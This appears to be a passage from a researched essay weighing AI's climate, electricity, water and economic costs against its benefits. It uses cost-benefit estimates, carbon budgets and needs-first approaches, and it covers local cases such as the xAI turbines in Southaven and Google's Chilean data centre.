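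The large effect arises when AI also makes the whole economy more productive. If AI eventually raised world output by 25%, the simulator's warming in 2100 would increase from 3.3 to 3.6°C. By the same rule of thumb, an extra 0.3°C would require roughly 670 billion tonnes of CO2, or 9 billion a year, nearly a quarter of current emissions from energy. Emissions in this scenario therefore grow almost in proportion to output. The IEA expects a weaker link between the two, because AI should add most to knowledge-based services in rich countries, where growth takes less energy. The scenario also assumes no new climate policies. With a cleaner energy supply, the same growth would cause less warming.

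Climate Interactive's *Data centers and artificial intelligence (AI) FAQs* says that the simulator's productivity boost is set to zero by default because estimates of it vary so much. The simulator also doesn't directly represent AI's climate solutions or its use in oil and gas, though users can approximate these by changing other settings, such as the cost of renewables or fossil fuels. It can show how damaging a delay would be under given assumptions, but it can't predict whether AI will offset the emissions it adds. Climate Interactive expects the long-term benefits to outweigh those emissions, but that is a judgement rather than a result of the model.

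Carbon Pulse's *Rapid AI rollout could add nearly 3 bln tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports a study estimating that AI infrastructure could add almost 3 billion tonnes of CO2 before AI begins to save more than it emits. That is about a month of the world's energy emissions and would warm the planet by just over a thousandth of a degree, at 0.45°C per trillion tonnes. The added emissions become a serious climate problem only if AI also leads people to produce much more, or to extract much more oil and gas, before the economy stops depending on fossil fuels.

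## Ways of weighing the costs against the benefits

Weighing a model's costs against its benefits means comparing unlike things, such as a tonne of CO2 and a heated flat. One approach converts everything into money. Another allocates resources to people's most urgent needs first. A third sets a limit on total pollution that no amount of benefit can justify exceeding.

### The Stanford cost-benefit equation

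In 2021, researchers at Stanford University proposed an equation for deciding whether to release a foundation model, meaning a large model that people can adapt to many tasks:

V = S − C − E − O

V is the model's net value in dollars over its lifetime. S is its social and environmental benefit, C is the damage from its carbon emissions, E is the cost of its energy, and O is the damage from its other environmental effects, such as pollution from chip factories. C equals the tonnes emitted multiplied by the social cost of carbon, which is the estimated damage in dollars from one more tonne of CO2.

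Suppose a model brings benefits worth $100 million and uses 100 GWh. The electricity costs $13 million at 13 cents per kWh. Generating it emits 42,000 tonnes of CO2 at 420 grams per kWh, which does $8 million of damage at $190 a tonne. If other damage comes to $4 million, the net value V is $75 million and the model passes. But the Stanford researchers also ask whether something simpler would bring a similar benefit. If a smaller model brought $90 million of benefits with a tenth of the energy use and other damage, its net value would be $87.5 million, making it the better choice.

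The developer pays for E, but C and O are mostly external damage, meaning harm from pollution to people who neither caused it nor were compensated for it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the price of AI doesn't fully include this damage, and that AI's share of it is hard to separate from that of other computing.

### External damage from American data centres

Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimated the external damage from powering about 2,800 American data centres in 2025. Muller calculated each centre's electricity use from its power and its power usage effectiveness (PUE), assuming that it ran at 55% of capacity. The total was about 250 TWh. Muller then multiplied each centre's use by the average emissions per kWh in its region to estimate the pollution, and used a model of air quality and health to estimate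 early deaths from the local pollution.

Muller valued each death at about $10 million. Economists derive such figures from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. For greenhouse gases, Muller used a social cost of carbon of $190 a tonne.

The damage came to $24.6 billion, about 80% of it from greenhouse gases and the rest from local air pollution. Muller gives a range of $10 billion to $33 billion. The low end uses a social cost of carbon of $50. The high end assumes that the data centres ran at 75% of capacity. This raises the estimate of electricity used but not the harm per kilowatt-hour, so it doesn't affect whether a particular prompt is worthwhile.

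Muller assumed that 15% of the electricity went to AI, which makes AI responsible for 38 TWh and $3.7 billion of damage. If AI adds 0.5% to American GDP, or about $150 billion, the damage is 2.4% of the gain. If AI adds only 0.1%, the damage is about 12% of the gain.

The 15% may be too low, because AI-focused centres may use as much as two-fifths of data centres' electricity. But even if AI caused all $24.6 billion of the damage, it would need to add only 0.08% to GDP to outweigh it. The assumed gain is less certain than the damage, because forecasts of AI's effect on productivity differ enormously and GDP counts the construction of data centres whether or not anyone benefits from what they compute. The ratio is similar, at 2.2%, if the benefit is instead taken to be the $172 billion that Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated from users' stated valuations, but that estimate also has problems.

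Muller's figures suggest that a tax equal to the damage would be about 10 cents per kWh, three-quarters of the average commercial electricity price of 13 cents. If electricity makes up a quarter of the cost of an answer, as John Q assumes, the tax would raise that cost by about a fifth.

### How the social cost of carbon changes the total

The social cost of carbon adds up damage over centuries, so it depends heavily on the discount rate. This is the percentage by which economists reduce the value of future damage for each year of delay. At 2% a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as $138 today. At 3% it counts as $52, and at 5% as less than $8.

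Official American estimates of the social cost of carbon have changed with the government. The journalist Lisa Friedman reports that the Obama administration used $42 a tonne, the first Trump administration less than $5, and the Biden administration $190. The current administration has dropped the measure. Academic estimates vary even more. In *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024) adjusted published estimates to match experts' views on model design and discount rates. Their average was $283, with a 90% range of $32 to $874. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, Bilal and Känzig (2024) estimated more than $1,200. They measured the economic effects of changes in global temperature, which is more closely linked to extreme weather than the national temperatures used in earlier studies.

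The table shows Muller's results recalculated for different values. Its last column compares AI's 15% share of the damage with a gain of 0.5% of GDP.

| Social cost of carbon, per tonne | Who used or estimated it | Total damage, billions | Damage per kWh | AI's damage as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | first Trump administration, at most | $5 | 2 cents | 0.5% |
| $50 | Biden administration, early value | $10 | 4 cents | 1% |
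| $190 | Biden administration, later value | $25 | 10 cents | 2.4% |
| $283 | Moore and colleagues | $34 | 14 cents | 3.4% |
| $1,200 | Bilal and Känzig | $131 | 52 cents | 13% |

The choice of social cost of carbon changes the total damage 26-fold, but the gain from AI exceeds the damage in every row. The two would be equal only if the social cost of carbon were above $9,000 a tonne. The dispute over the right value therefore matters a great deal for setting a tax, but much less for judging whether AI's electricity is worth its damage, provided that the gain is anywhere near 0.5%.

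The International Monetary Fund (IMF) made a similar comparison for the whole world in *Power Hungry* (2025), using a multi-country economic model. Axios' *IMF study shows concern — but not panic — over AI's climate toll* (2025) reports that it put the social cost of 1.3 to 1.7 billion tonnes of extra emissions at $50.7 to $66.3 billion, which the IMF called minor beside the expected economic gains. The calculation covered 2025 to 2030 and priced emissions at $39 a tonne, according to Modern Power Systems' *AI's economic gains outweigh carbon cost, says the IMF*. At $190 a tonne, the cost would be about $250 to $320 billion. That is less than 0.5% of one year's world output, and the IMF expects AI to add about half a percentage point to growth every year.

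### The damage from one prompt

If each kWh of electricity does 10 cents of damage, a 0.24 Wh prompt to Gemini does about 0.002 cents of damage, and a task that uses a thousand times as much energy does about 2 cents. If a person's time is worth $30 an hour, a minute saved is worth 50 cents, which outweighs the damage from about 20,000 short prompts or 20 heavy tasks. A social cost of carbon of $1,200 would raise the damage from a heavy task to about 12 cents, the value of about 15 seconds of the person's time.

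This calculation leaves out several things:

- Training and research may use as much electricity as answering people does, which would double the damage.
- Muller used the average mix of power plants. If fossil fuel plants supply the extra electricity, the damage is probably nearer 13 cents per kWh, partly because Chen and colleagues' study of which plants ran harder implies about twice as many deaths per TWh.
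- Making the chips adds little carbon compared with running them on the American grid, but nobody has put a reliable price on the toxic pollution from mining.
- At a typical tap-water price of about 0.2 cents a litre, even the highest estimate of a prompt's water use, 2.6 millilitres, costs 0.0005 cents. The real cost could be much higher in a drought.
- An answer can be wrong. If one in 60 contains a mistake that costs the user an hour, the mistakes cancel an average saving of one minute per answer.
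- A useless prompt causes damage and saves no time.

Doubling the electricity, using 13 cents per kWh and adding the water would bring the damage from a short prompt to about 0.007 cents, which is still trivial beside the 50-cent benefit. Errors can wipe out that benefit, so whether a short prompt is worthwhile depends almost entirely on whether the answer is good.

### Counting the emissions from economic growth

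Muller counts only the electricity that data centres use. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, also count emissions from the economic growth that AI causes. They added an AI industry to DICE, a well-known model in which output causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming reduces output. In their version, AI can raise productivity, automate more work, cut emissions in other industries, and help people adapt to a hotter climate.

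In one modelled future, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and income per person grows by 2.1% a year instead of slowing to 1.8% by 2100. In the other, AI's effect resembles that of an industrial revolution, and growth reaches 4.1%. With today's weak climate policies, AI adds 0.1°C of warming by 2100 in the slower-growth future and 0.8°C in the faster one. Climate costs cancel roughly a fifth of AI's economic gains in the first case and a quarter in the second.

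These shares are many times Muller's 2.4% because they include emissions from extra factories, travel and consumption. They may be too high, since computing alone adds 9.9 billion tonnes of CO2 a year by 2100 in the slower-growth future, about eight times the default projection for data centres in the En-ROADS simulator. The result also depends on governments doing little for 75 years. With the carbon tax that maximises welfare in the model, climate costs offset only 3.6% of the gains in the slower-growth future and 1.1% in the faster one.

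In the model, AI brings a net gain even without the tax. But the model represents humanity as one average household, so it can't show whether everyone shares the gain or it goes to people who are already rich.

### Arguments for and against using money

Expressing costs and benefits in money makes it possible to compare the cost of a prompt with the value of a minute of work, or the value of a data centre with the deaths its electricity causes. It also makes the assumptions visible, so a critic can change one and recalculate the result. Governments that refuse to put a price on carbon still set one implicitly when they decide how much to spend on reducing emissions.

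The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone*, written by an economist who worked on the Biden administration's estimates, argues that nobody can meaningfully estimate the social cost of carbon. The models leave out effects such as migration and conflict, and an analyst can get virtually any value by swapping one reasonable assumption for another. The article also cites the philosopher Paul Kelleher, who objects that the official method adds up what people would pay to avoid climate damage, which gives less weight to harm to poor people because they can pay less. Valuing uses of language models by what users would pay has the same problem, since it ranks a wealthy user's birthday poem above the tenant's letter.

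*Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024) objects more broadly that many harms from these models are hard to track or measure, including those that arise when a few companies control the technology. A total that claims to include everything will therefore tend to leave these harms out.

These objections do little to weaken the result for a single prompt, where the benefit could be thousands of times larger than the damage. They are much stronger against a single estimate of AI's effect on the next century, because the damage then depends on how societies will cope with temperatures they have never experienced, and the benefit depends on growth that may never happen.

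### Sufficiency and digital sobriety

Sufficiency means asking whether a use is needed at all before making it more efficient. *Plateau That Never Comes* defines digital sufficiency, following Santarius and colleagues, as lowering the total energy and resources that digital technology requires. The principle applies to hardware, software, users and the economy. For example, an operator could keep servers for longer, and an office program could leave its AI features off until someone asks for them. The paper also puts the burden of justifying expansion on the company that wants to expand.

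Digital sobriety, the practice of using software only when necessary, applies a similar idea to individual choices. Jennings and colleagues tested it on 148 software prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. They judged 64 of the prompts, or 43%, unnecessary because a search engine or a manual could have supplied the answer. Many of these asked for facts, such as how a standard sorting method works. Another 61 needed reasoning about the user's particular situation, and the remaining 23 were requests made for convenience.

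Jennings and colleagues suggest that avoiding unnecessary prompts could cut energy use by up to 43%, but the saving would probably be much smaller. They selected only prompts that contained a question or a request for an explanation, which favours simple lookups. These tend to have short answers, while long tasks use most of the electricity. They put the energy used by a search at 0.03 Wh, against 0.3 Wh for a chatbot, but a 75-watt laptop uses the difference in 13 seconds, so a search that keeps the laptop on that much longer saves nothing.

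Their test also doesn't measure need in Doyal and Gough's sense. A prompt passes if the task requires a language model, whether or not anyone needs the task done. A request for an elaborate parody of the office newsletter therefore passes, while a student's question about how a sorting method works fails, even though the answer may be part of the student's education.

### The energy a decent life requires

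A stricter way to put needs first is to estimate the energy required for everyone's basic needs and give those needs priority. *Providing Decent Living with Minimum Energy*, by Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, estimates that everyone could live decently in 2050 on no more energy than the world used in 1960, despite a much larger population. This would require advanced technology and a large fall in consumption among people who now use far more than they need. The University of Leeds' *Decent living for all does not have to cost the Earth* notes that the study's basics include computer networks, universal health care and schooling to the age of 19. A needs-first approach therefore still has room for some data centres.

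Jarmo Kikstra estimates that the same standard of living requires about 9 gigajoules (2,500 kWh) of energy per person a year in South Asia and 36 gigajoules (10,000 kWh) in North America. The difference comes from climate and transport. The table compares data centres' electricity use with these amounts.

| Electricity use | kWh per person a year | Share of a decent life's energy |
|---|---|---|
| One tenant's letter every day | 0.5 | 0.02% in South Asia |
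| AI-focused data centres, world, 2025, high estimate | 26 | 1% in South Asia |
| All data centres, world, 2025 | 59 | 2.4% in South Asia |
| All data centres, world, 2030 projection | 112 | 4.5% in South Asia |
| All data centres, United States, 2025 | 740 | 7.4% in North America |

American data centres also serve people abroad, so the last row overstates what Americans use. Data centres aren't the main reason people lack energy for basic needs. *Future Energy and Material Scenarios Based on Decent Living Standards* (2026), which maps 96 studies, finds that supplying the basics to everyone would take much less energy than people already use for consumption beyond the basics.

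A server in Virginia competes with homes and clinics in India mainly for things that are scarce worldwide, such as gas turbines and the remaining carbon budget. Switching it off doesn't heat a home or power a clinic there. *Securing decent living standards for all while reducing global energy use* (2021) reports that every country where most people live decently already uses much more energy per person than is compatible with limiting warming to 1.5°C.

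Putting needs first has a clear advantage over measuring benefits in money, because a poor person's heating counts for more than a rich person's entertainment. It also forces people to ask what an AI feature is for. But a prompt often doesn't show which need, if any, it serves. To find out, a provider would have to examine private conversations, and running a second model to judge each prompt would use electricity too. The approach is more practical for large decisions, such as whether a hospital or a search engine should add an AI feature, than for individual prompts.

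### The argument that large models fail the test

Rehak (2024), in *On the (im)possibility of sustainable artificial intelligence*, argues that large language models use so many resources, and depend on such exploitative supply chains, that only an extremely strong case could justify them, and that profit for a few companies is not such a case. Rehak sees some benefits but doubts that they outweigh the harms, and thinks society should decide collectively, preferably without the AI industry taking part.

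Rehak proposes two rules for any AI that remains in use. Researchers should stop using it to collect more environmental data when they know enough to act, since waiting for better data can become an excuse for delay. People should also use small models or ordinary statistics wherever these work well enough. The second rule is well supported, because a reply from the largest Llama 3.1 model takes about 60 times as much energy as one from the smallest.

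Rehak also argues that AI can't settle political questions. A program can optimise a city's traffic only after someone has decided whether to favour cars, bicycles, clean air or short journeys. That is a good reason not to expect AI to solve climate change by itself, but it isn't a reason to avoid using a model to write a letter.

Rehak's case against large models as a whole is weaker. It relies on the claim that people use them largely for misinformation, surveillance and "desire creation", whereas studies of real conversations find much tutoring, writing and practical advice. Rehak also calls the resource use astronomical without measuring it against a particular benefit. Small systems can't do everything, either. The model that reviewed clinicians' notes in Nairobi had to interpret free text about almost any illness, which is very hard to do with ordinary statistics. Rehak gives a good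 reason to make developers justify large models, but doesn't show that every use of them is unjustified.

### Whether personal use is too small to matter

*The environmental impact of ICT* puts the average Belgian's electricity use at about 19 kWh a day. Writing a few emails, summarising some articles and having short conversations with a chatbot takes a few tens of watt-hours. 30 Wh is less than 0.2% of that daily use, and enough to drive an electric car about 200 metres. Cycling instead of driving would save far more electricity than giving up the chatbot.

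If a habit makes up a tiny share of each person's electricity use, it also makes up a tiny share of everyone's combined use. This holds despite the usual objection that small uses add up. ChatGPT, for example, uses an estimated 750 MWh a day, which is about 0.001% of the world's electricity.

Other versions of the reply are stronger. One is that some personal uses aren't small. *The environmental impact of ICT* cites an IEA figure of about 115 Wh for a six-second video, so ten videos a day would use 6% as much electricity as the average Belgian. Twenty agent tasks a day at 150 Wh each would use 16%. Another is that many uses aren't personal choices, because companies add AI to websites and programs without asking. A third is that steady demand helps companies justify new data centres and larger models.

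So the tenant has little reason to feel guilty about the letter. People who care about AI's electricity use would achieve more by not generating unnecessary videos or running unnecessary agent tasks, or by supporting rules for companies, than by giving up short prompts.

### Fixed limits

Uses of AI that are each worthwhile could together cause too much warming. A carbon budget addresses this by limiting total CO2 emissions to the amount that would keep warming below a chosen level. At 0.45°C of warming per trillion tonnes of CO2, each tenth of a degree allows about 220 billion tonnes, or six years of the world's energy emissions at the 2024 rate. Once governments have set the budget, AI's benefits can justify giving it a larger share but can't increase the total.

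For data centres, a limit on emissions becomes a limit on electricity:

electricity allowed = emissions allowed × share of emissions from electricity ÷ carbon intensity

The Shift Project (2025), a French think tank, gives two examples of how the sector could cut its emissions by 90%. Data centres could use 200 TWh a year at 111 grams per kWh, or 1,000 TWh at 25 grams. Both would emit about 25 million tonnes, including the manufacture of the hardware. At the 250 grams per kWh implied by the IEA's first projection for 2035, the same limit would allow only about 95 TWh, a fifth of what data centres used in 2025. The 950 TWh that the IEA projects for 2030 would stay within the limit only if data centres everywhere ran on electricity nearly as clean as France's.

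Cleaner electricity might not be enough. The Shift Project's *Intelligence artificielle, données, calculs* argues that France can't become carbon neutral by 2050 unless it caps its data centres' electricity use at around 40 TWh. That is nearly 600 kWh per person, ten times the present world average, so even this strict cap may be too high for every country to adopt. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, has published a joint statement demanding that AI stay within planetary boundaries, which cover pressures such as water use as well as climate change.

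The main advantage of a fixed limit on emissions is that it works even if nobody can measure the benefits or predict the damage. People can't use an inflated forecast of AI's value to justify more emissions. The limit also prevents a rebound in total emissions, because efficiency gains can only increase the number of answers produced within it. And it suits harms that money can't undo, such as the loss of an ice sheet.

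But a limit for data centres alone can be wasteful. It could stop an operator from emitting one extra tonne to run software that saves ten tonnes in a factory. A limit for the whole economy avoids this, because the factory's saving offsets the data centre's extra emissions. Britain uses a related method. The Center on Global Energy Policy notes that in 2009 it stopped basing the value of carbon on estimated damage and began basing it on national climate targets. Officials can use the resulting price to compare projects.

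A limit on warming may also cost little compared with AI's benefits. In Ye and colleagues' model, under a 2°C limit, climate costs and the cost of cutting emissions together cancel 10.6% of AI's gains in the slower-growth future and 3% in the faster one. Both figures are higher than with the ideal carbon tax but well below those with weak policies. The limit also raises the best level of AI investment in 2100 from 3.3% to 3.7% of output in the slower-growth future, because AI produces greater gains when climate change does less damage to the economy.

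### A joke video and a hospital triage assistant

Suppose someone makes a six-second joke video that takes 115 Wh and is worth 10 cents to them. *GreenZ* (2026), a framework for designing sustainable software, describes a high-value use in which staff read patients' notes to decide how urgently each person needs care, and a model would suggest the urgency category. Suppose each suggestion takes 2 Wh and saves two minutes of work at $30 an hour.

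| Approach | Joke video | Triage suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 1.1 cents of damage against 10 cents of benefit, so it passes | 0.02 cents of damage against $1 of time saved, so it passes unless errors cost more |
| Needs first | Low priority, since many other things provide amusement | High priority, if simpler changes can't improve triage enough |
| Fixed limit of 200 TWh a year | A billion a day would take 42 TWh, a fifth of the limit | A billion a year would take 0.002 TWh, or 0.001% of the limit |

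*GreenZ* uses nine questions to test whether AI is justified, including whether ordinary rules or a better-designed form would solve the problem. Triage doesn't pass automatically, because patients need prompt care, which may not require a language model. Fixed rules can't interpret the varied language in the notes, but a better form might help, so the staff should try that first. If they do add the model, a person must make every decision, and the clinic should consider removing the feature if staff reject more than 30% of its suggestions after a 90-day trial. Electricity hardly affects the balance of costs and benefits, but if one suggestion in 10,000 caused a delay that did $10,000 of harm, that harm would cancel the value of all the time saved.

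The approaches give different results for the video. If a billion people each made one every day, the videos would cause about $4 billion of damage a year and, at 10 cents each, provide $36 billion of enjoyment. In money, the benefit exceeds the damage, even though the videos would use a fifth of the electricity allowed under the limit. A carbon price would do little to discourage them. At $300 a tonne and the average American carbon intensity, each video's emissions would cost about 1.2 cents. Most people would probably pay, so the cuts in emissions would have to come from cleaner power stations or other industries. A government that wanted to keep the electricity for clinics would have to restrict the videos directly and defend its judgement that they matter less.

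## Who bears the costs and who gets the benefits

A billion joke videos a day could bring more enjoyment than damage and still leave many people worse off, because most viewers don't live near the power plants. Suppose a data centre is worth $10 a year to each of ten million users, while its noise and pollution cost each of 20,000 neighbours $500 a year. The benefits come to $100 million and the damage to $10 million, so the project easily passes a cost-benefit test. A neighbour who also uses the service still loses $490 a year. An extra $1 a year from each user would cover the neighbours' losses, but a project passes this test, which economists call the Kaldor-Hicks criterion, if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

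The users of a popular model live all over the world, but the noise, exhaust and water shortages from data centres affect particular towns. Climate damage comes later, much of it in hot, poor countries. emLab's *Mapping the environmental costs of U.S. data centers* finds no systematic tendency to build in areas with lower incomes or larger non-White populations. Developers choose places where few people live, and districts with planned centres are about a fifth as densely populated as those without one. This limits the number of people harmed near the data centres, but the power plants that supply them may be near different people.

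### How a data centre changes other people's bills

An electricity bill covers energy costs, such as fuel, which depend on how much power people use. It also covers the fixed cost of existing power plants and lines, which the utility spreads over every kilowatt-hour it sells. A new data centre raises the price of energy because the grid has to call on more expensive plants, but it lowers the fixed cost per kilowatt-hour because the utility sells more power.

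In a hypothetical example, a utility sells 10 TWh a year and has fixed costs of $600 million. A data centre drawing about 230 megawatts adds 2 TWh of sales and raises the energy cost from 5 to 5.3 cents per kWh. It may also need new plants and lines costing $300 million a year.

| Situation | Fixed costs, cents per kWh | Energy, cents per kWh | Price for other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | 6.0 | 5.0 | 11.0 |
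| It uses spare capacity | 5.0 | 5.3 | 10.3 |
| It needs new equipment, and all customers share the cost | 7.5 | 5.3 | 12.8 |
| It needs new equipment and pays for all of it, but for none of the old | 6.0 | 5.3 | 11.3 |
| The utility builds the equipment, but the data centre never opens | 9.0 | 5.0 | 14.0 |

Regulators decide who pays for the new equipment, and in this case their decision changes the price by 1.5 cents. Households do worst if the data centre never opens, which is a real risk because developers often ask several utilities for a connection before they choose a site.

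The IEA says that data centres need not raise electricity prices under the right conditions. Surplus supply and steady new demand help, because the grid's fixed costs are then spread over more electricity. Where supply is tight, grid operators need better forecasts of which projects will go ahead, and regulators need to charge data centres fairly for upgrades. Grid operators can also offer a faster connection to data centres that agree to cut their use at busy times, since a grid needs enough plants and lines for its busiest hours, even if they sit idle for the rest of the year.

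### Measured effects on prices

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* that the growth of data centres between 2019 and 2024 cut the electricity price for the average American household by 6%. Two of the three work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electricity companies.

Comparing states that have many data centres with states that have few wouldn't establish this, because developers may prefer states where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used the length of highway that a 1947 plan gave each state, which helps predict where data centres went, perhaps because fibre-optic cables follow main roads. They argue that, after adjusting for population and economic output, highway length in the plan has no other connection with recent electricity prices. That is plausible but hard to check, and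 the plan is a fairly weak predictor of where data centres are. Still, prices in Virginia, where data centres use over 20% of the electricity, rose at close to the average rate.

The main exception is PJM, the grid that serves about 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available in a future year. The price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $269.92 a year later, and has been at least $325 since, according to the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). The price would have gone higher without temporary caps.

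According to Utility Dive (2026), PJM's independent market monitor calculates that data centres added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to wholesale prices through these charges in the first seven months of 2026. That is just over 1 cent per kWh, or about $9 a month for an average American household if its supplier passes on the full amount. The figure excludes any effect data centres have on the price of energy itself or on transmission costs.

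Much of this money pays for demand that doesn't exist yet. According to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026), the monitor found that forecasts of unbuilt data centres raised prices in one auction by 61%, while existing and committed ones raised them by 4%. The association's headline gives the cost of these forecasts as $47 billion over three years, which looks like a mistake. By the monitor's later figures in Utility Dive, all capacity in three auctions cost roughly $47 billion, and data centres, both built and unbuilt, accounted for $23 billion of that.

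Increases were smaller on other American grids. *Don't blame the data centers* compares zones outside California and finds that wholesale prices rose by $3.44 per megawatt-hour, or a third of a cent per kWh, in the year after a data centre arrived.

Household electricity could become more expensive over the next few years. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled the 371 data centres announced in Texas, which would have a combined demand of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In their model, household costs between May and October rose by 1.64 cents per kWh, or by 1.28 to 2.26 cents depending on which year's weather they used. Higher wholesale prices caused 68% of the increase, and new transmission caused the rest. Developers will probably drop many of these projects, but that may reduce costs less than expected,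 because a quarter of the announced demand was enough to produce 60% of the wholesale increase.

These results are compatible because the earlier growth mostly came when grids had room for it. Watten and colleagues warn that supply constraints could reverse their finding. Location also matters. In the Texas model, 5 gigawatts of new demand with no new infrastructure left about 500 times as much electricity undelivered at Childress, a small town with weak connections, as in Houston.

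### The gas turbines at Southaven

In the Texas model, building gas plants beside the data centres cut the increase in household costs to 0.92 cents per kWh, but people living near the plants breathe the exhaust. xAI, now part of SpaceX, built such a plant in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from its Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis. Residents of Boxtown, a historically Black part of Memphis, had already fought similar turbines at the first Colossus, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*.

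Under the Clean Air Act, a company needs a permit before it builds a major source of air pollution. In July 2025, Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that its turbines were exempt because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than 12 months. xAI began installing them in August. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026, and its complaint listed at least 27 turbines with a total capacity of 495 megawatts, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). By mid-May there were 57. The NAACP says that each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds (91 tonnes) and is over 100 feet long, according to *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk's xAI to Shut Down* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

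According to the complaint, the 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* also lists up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, which can cause cancer. The nearest homes are half a mile away, and an elementary school is within about a mile. Earthjustice represents the NAACP, and its figures are for potential emissions, not measured ones. The American Lung Association also gives the county failing grades for ozone and particles. Those grades are based on readings from before the turbines arrived, so they are evidence that the air was already bad, not that xAI made it worse.

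Much of the pollution was probably avoidable. According to Earthjustice's *The Battle to Stop the AI Industry's Illegal Pollution*, the best available controls would cut nitrogen oxides by about 90%. That would bring 1,700 tons down to about 170. xAI could have run the same data centre with far less harm to its neighbours if it had waited for a permit and fitted the controls.

xAI replies that it relied on the state's advice. In August it told the court that a sudden shutdown would cause "catastrophic harms" and that its chatbot, Grok, would largely stop working, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sounds Alarm Over Power Shutdown* (2026). The federal Justice Department had intervened on the company's side in June. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, argued that xAI's $20 billion investment would create thousands of jobs and keep other customers' electricity rates from rising, as Our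 Tupelo's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk's xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) reports.

On 19 October the court rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the case, and on 30 October it rejected xAI's. Judge Debra Brown held that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that the state's advice doesn't bind a federal court. The lawsuit can continue, but these rulings don't settle what xAI must pay. The maximum penalty is $124,426 a day for each violation. At that rate, one violation lasting a year would cost xAI $45 million, about 0.2% of the investment, and 27 would cost $1.2 billion.

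The plant is likely to stay. The state's permit board upheld a permit for 41 permanent turbines after a hearing on 9 and 10 November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*).

### Water in Cerrillos, Chile

In 2020, Chile approved a $200 million Google data centre in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, that could have drawn 169 litres of groundwater a second, or 14.6 million litres a day. That would supply nearly 100,000 people using 150 litres a day each. Central Chile had been in drought for a decade, and residents campaigned against the project. In February 2024, an environmental court told Google to reconsider the project's effect on the aquifer in a changing climate. In September, Reuters reported that Google would start the application again, with air cooling.

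The 169 litres was a maximum, so the data centre might have used much less. Google also planned it before ChatGPT existed, for services such as search. The dispute still shows how a local water limit can change a design. Air cooling usually takes more electricity, so it moves some of the harm from the aquifer to the places that generate the power. That is probably a good trade in Santiago, where water is scarce and most electricity is renewable, but it would be a bad one in a wet region that burns coal.

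### Who uses the models

People in rich countries use AI more than people in poor countries. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the global North used it in late 2025, compared with 14.1% in the global South. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 found that Israelis used Claude about seven times as much as expected from their share of the world's working-age population, while Nigerians used it a fifth as much as expected. But according to OpenAI, ChatGPT use was growing over four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest by May 2025, though from a low base.

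Price is one obstacle to using large language models. A $20 monthly subscription costs about 0.3% of average income per person in the United States and 9% in India. OpenAI introduced a plan for under $5 a month in India in 2025, and free versions are available in most countries, but people still need a device and an internet connection. Use also varies with education within countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of American college graduates had used ChatGPT, compared with 18% of adults with no education beyond high school.

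The language a person uses affects both the quality of a model's answers and their cost. Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues, in *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (2023), found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Where a language needs more tokens, a business that pays by the token pays more for the same answer, which also takes longer and uses more electricity. Developers have narrowed the gap. For a sample of Gujarati, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, needed about 23% as many tokens as its predecessor.

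The wider economic gains may be just as uneven, since the IEA expects them mainly in rich countries, above all the United States.

### Profits, taxes and jobs

Users receive much of the benefit without paying for it, but the financial gains go mainly to shareholders. *AI First* (Yau, Haugen and colleagues, 2026) cites a JP Morgan estimate that the market value of four large technology companies and their chip suppliers rose from $3 trillion to $18 trillion in a few years. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest tenth of American households own nearly 90% of the shares that households hold. Yau and colleagues, who write for a progressive think tank, also say that Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet avoided $50 billion in federal taxes in 2025. Some of that tax is probably only deferred, because American law lets companies deduct the cost of new equipment early.

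Local tax revenue is the strongest argument for a town to host a data centre. *Data Centers in Virginia*, a 2024 report by the state legislature's audit commission, found that data centres provided from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue in the five areas with the most established industry. A typical centre employs about 1,500 workers at the peak of construction but only about 50 once it is running, so claims of thousands of jobs mostly describe construction. The small workforce also helps the town, which collects the tax without having to provide many more school places or roads. But the state gave up $928 million in one year through a sales tax exemption, so taxpayers elsewhere in Virginia helped pay for the gains of a few counties.

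President Trump has accused communities that block data centres of choosing poverty, according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026). The accusation has some force for a town with few other sources of tax revenue. It has less where the state has exempted the developer from much of the tax, or where people near the power plant serving the data centre live across a border and receive none of the revenue.

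### Public opinion and blocked projects

Americans turned against data centres quickly in 2026. *Americans' views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026), published in September, reports a Pew survey of 10,548 adults that repeated questions from January.

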